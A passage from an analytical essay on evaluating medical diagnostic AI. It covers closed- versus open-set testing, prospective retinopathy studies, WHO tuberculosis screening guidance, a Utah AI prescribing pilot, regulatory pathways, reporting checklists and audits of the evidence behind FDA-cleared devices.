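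The change of hospital may be only one reason the external figure is lower. The two figures come from different studies, so they don't show how much any one program's performance fell. Four of the seven external studies, but only six of the other 27, tried to tell plaques that had caused symptoms from plaques that hadn't. That task seems to be harder, since its pooled AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the other two main tasks. The five studies that the reviewers rated at low risk of bias also had a pooled AUC of 0.86, but this is weak support for the external figure because they are probably among the seven external studies.

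Vaussenat and colleagues tested the same programs in both settings. Their skin program was trained on images from Vienna. On images from Barcelona, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, a drop of 16.5 points, or 14 points from the fairer starting point of 79.5%. Its sensitivity for melanoma fell from 45% to 19%. The program had seven possible answers and no way to reject an image, so these results again measure how well it names diseases it was trained to recognize.

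The chest X-ray test was closed as well, since every external image was either normal or showed viral pneumonia. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. The AUC was still 0.949, but the program wrongly flagged 41% of the normal X-rays. It detected 99.4% of the pneumonias, but that figure may be too high. The external database lists the program's training collection, from a children's hospital in Guangzhou, as the source of its viral pneumonia images. If that is correct, the only external images were some of the normal X-rays.

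A closed external test can still reveal most of a drop in performance. In the 2019 skin challenge, the change in image source lowered the median score much more than the unknown diseases did. A hospital choosing between a closed test on its own images and an open-set test on someone else's might well learn more from the closed test.

### Prospective studies

In a prospective study, researchers decide whom to include and how to analyse the results, then enrol patients as they arrive. Two programs that screen eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy did well on stored images and were then tested in such studies.

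Google's program performed almost as well in hospitals as it had on stored photographs. In 2016, its AUC was 0.99 on two collections of these photographs. Gulshan, Rajan and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of a Deep-Learning Algorithm vs Manual Grading for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy in India*, then tested it on 3,049 people with diabetes at two Indian hospitals, where its AUC was 0.963 and 0.980. Sensitivity was about the same as before, at 89% and 92%, but specificity fell from 98% to 92% and 95%. That is a good result, but the program raised false alarms at least twice as often as in the earlier test.

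The other program, IDx-DR, had detected 96.8% of cases in a public collection of French photographs. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American clinics. Sensitivity fell to 87.2% in the trial, while specificity rose from 87.0% to 90.7%. Part of the fall could come from a stricter reference diagnosis, because the trial's expert graders had wider photographs and retinal scans that the program didn't receive. Sensitivity still exceeded the 85% minimum the researchers had set in advance, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the program that year.

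Neither accuracy figure covers patients whose photographs a program can't read. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied Google's program in Thai clinics, where nurses often took the photographs in rooms that weren't dark enough. The program rejected 21% of 1,838 images. An intention-to-diagnose analysis would count the patients with rejected images.

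### When a narrow test may be enough

A closed-set test is arguably sufficient if the intended use is equally narrow. A program doesn't need to recognize lung cancer if nobody ever relies on it to determine whether a patient has the disease. A narrow use is also easier to test well, because researchers can concentrate on the patients and decisions that matter.

The World Health Organization (WHO) takes roughly this approach to programs that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the WHO recommends these programs for people aged 15 and over, in groups where systematic screening is already advisable, and only as a step before a laboratory test. It excludes children because their tuberculosis often looks different and there isn't enough evidence on them. If the program flags someone with lung cancer, the laboratory test should come back negative, so the person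 is unlikely to get the wrong treatment. The clinic still needs a plan for people who have an abnormal X-ray but no tuberculosis.

Utah is trying a narrow use with less human involvement. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a state-approved pilot that began on October 5 lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

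The short list of treatments limits the harm that a wrong prescription can do, but people without acne may still ask for one. Someone with rosacea, for example, may believe they have acne because the two can look alike. Deciding who has acne is therefore an open-set task even if the list of treatments is closed, and a test that included only acne patients would not show whether the AI can identify people who don't have it.

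The staged review is a sensible way to look for such patients, but each stage covers few patients. If one patient in 200 has a particular look-alike condition, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it, and an 8% chance that none of the first 500 does. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could be as high as 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). If they find none in the first 500, the limit is 0.6%.

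The argument for narrow tests is sound when something outside the program keeps out patients with other conditions or catches the program's mistakes, but writing "for acne only" in the instructions doesn't do either.

### Open-world benchmarks before deployment

The best argument for open-world benchmarks is that ordinary clinical studies include too few patients with any one rare disease. A disease that affects one patient in 1,000 will be absent from 37% of studies with 1,000 patients. A benchmark can collect 100 such cases from many hospitals and test every product on them, and no patient is harmed if a program gets them all wrong. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar platform for tuberculosis programs, which is run by the diagnostics organisation FIND and tests the programs on X-rays mostly from low- and middle-income countries. The platform keeps testing separate from the companies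 that sell the programs, although it isn't specifically a test of unknown diseases.

The mix of patients in a benchmark is artificial. In Clinical AIBench, for instance, the share of unknown cases was high because of how the researchers divided the data. An overall score from such a test doesn't predict performance anywhere. But if the benchmark reports the share of each disease that a program rejects or flags, a clinic can apply those shares to its own mix of patients, as in the example with 1,000 patients.

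A harder problem is that someone has to choose the unknown diseases. The experiments on rejection showed that a program can reliably reject one unfamiliar disease and accept another, so good results on 50 chosen diseases don't guarantee good results on the next one. Developers who know the benchmark can also prepare for it. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. If a program calls half of all scars cancerous, a clinic has a reason not to use it yet, but a program that passes may still fail on a disease the test didn't include.

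### Testing on the clinic's own patients

The third view is that only a local or prospective study can justify a claim about a particular clinic. With any other method, the hospital must assume that its patients resemble patients elsewhere. A local study includes the hospital's own patients, scanners and missing records, as well as combinations of problems that no benchmark designer thought of.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, the WHO advises tuberculosis screening programmes to decide what sensitivity they need, choose the threshold using local data, and run a short prospective study to check that the threshold works. The study also shows how many people will need a laboratory test. Local data are useful because people with past tuberculosis or chronic lung disease may produce more false alarms, and the number of such people varies from place to place.

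Local studies also have limits. Suppose a clinic tests a program on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have cancer, and it detects 45 of the cancers. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 79% to 96%. Dividing the cancers by type would leave some groups with two or three patients. The study also needs a reliable diagnosis for patients the program didn't flag, which may mean scanning or following up people who seem well. Many clinics can't afford that, and the results can stop applying when the scanner or the software changes.

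Researchers can also make a prospective study closed-set by excluding patients with other diseases or poor images. Readers can't tell from the word "prospective" in a title whether a study excluded these patients.

I would therefore reject the "only" in this view.

A local study gives the best evidence about common conditions and about the threshold, but a clinic has to get its evidence about rare diseases from elsewhere. WHO advises programmes to use both sources, with independent benchmarking before they buy the software and local checks before they rely on it.

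### What regulators and reporting standards require

In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 668 of 691 devices (97%) took this route. Showing equivalence doesn't always require a new study of patients, and the evidence has to support only the device's stated intended use.

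The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also requires the evidence to address a device's intended purpose. The EU's AI Act, whose requirements for medical devices have not yet taken effect, adds that test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. These requirements can conflict, because a developer could take "complete" as a reason to drop patients with missing examinations, which would make the data less representative.

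Neither the 510(k) standard nor the AI Act's article on data requires testing on unknown diseases. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on how people talk about AI, finds that regulators offer too little guidance on how to evaluate these devices clinically.

STARD 2015, a reporting checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, covers who was eligible, whether researchers enrolled patients consecutively, and how they handled missing or indeterminate results. It includes a diagram of how many patients dropped out at each stage. Researchers should also report how severe the disease was in patients who had it and which other diagnoses the remaining patients had. Those other diagnoses are especially useful because they show whether the controls were healthy or had conditions that resemble the disease.

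STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends the STARD checklist to AI. Its planning paper, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explained that much of the evidence for diagnostic AI had been published without a reporting guideline designed for AI.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a 2024 checklist by Gary Collins, Karel Moons and colleagues, covers prediction models more broadly. Researchers following it should describe the target population and the model's purpose, say how representative the data are, and explain any omitted data. They should also identify differences between the training and test data in setting, eligibility, outcomes and inputs. Developers have to explain what a user should do when an input is poor or unavailable, which is close to explaining how the model will perform outside a test limited to complete cases. But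 none of the checklist's 52 items mentions diseases outside a model's list of classes.

These checklists allow exclusions but make them visible. PROBAST+AI, by Moons and colleagues, helps readers judge whether the exclusions matter. Its 18 questions about a model's evaluation include whether the inclusions and exclusions produced a representative dataset and whether the researchers handled missing data appropriately. It also separates risk of bias from applicability, which is whether the study fits the reader's intended use.

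That distinction suits closed-set tests. The comparison of four blistering diseases could be an unbiased measure of how well a language model tells those four apart and still have poor applicability to a clinic where patients also have lichen planus. It would be wrong to call the study "biased" for that reason, because the paper contains no claim that its result applies to such a clinic.

### What audits have found

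The evidence behind authorised devices is often too thin for anyone to check these points. The 691 devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting* are those that the FDA listed from 1995 to 2023. Their public summaries leave out a great deal:

| Information about the study | Devices that reported it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 368 (53%) |
| Sample size | 323 (47%) |
| Whether data collection was prospective | 305 (44%) |
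| Number of sites | 127 (18%) |
| Patients' demographic characteristics | 31 (4.5%) |

Of the 368 devices with a reported study design, 63 had case-control studies, the kind most open to spectrum bias, and six had randomised trials. Only 53 devices had any prospective data. The median sample was 300 patients. If 5% of them had the disease, as in the cancer example, that would be 15 patients. Many studies recruit a higher share of patients with the disease, but then the positive predictive value they measure doesn't apply in the clinic.

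When a public summary is missing information, a hospital can't use it to compare its patients with those in the test. The manufacturer may still have done the study, and the FDA may still have seen it.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review of 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, which had similar results. 24% of the devices had no clinical performance study, and only 8% of the investigations were prospective. The article also cites a finding that devices authorised without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. That is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that the missing studies caused the recalls, since manufacturers that skip clinical studies may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they test their software.

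Published research has similar gaps. Madi, Clarke-Farr and Bester (2026), in *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, rated none of 94 studies at low risk of bias in how they selected patients. They rated 63 at high risk, mainly for reusing public collections of old photographs, and 31 as unclear. Their ratings call for some caution, because they also rated three of the 94 at low risk overall, even though none was at low risk on patient selection.

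*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the largest of these audits, looked for tests on patient outcomes among all the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025, and found them for three. The researchers searched PubMed and followed links to trial registrations in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed trials that neither source connected to a device. Patient outcomes are a higher standard than accuracy, because a program can be as accurate in a clinic as it was in its test and still leave patients no better off, for instance if doctors would have found the same cancers without it.
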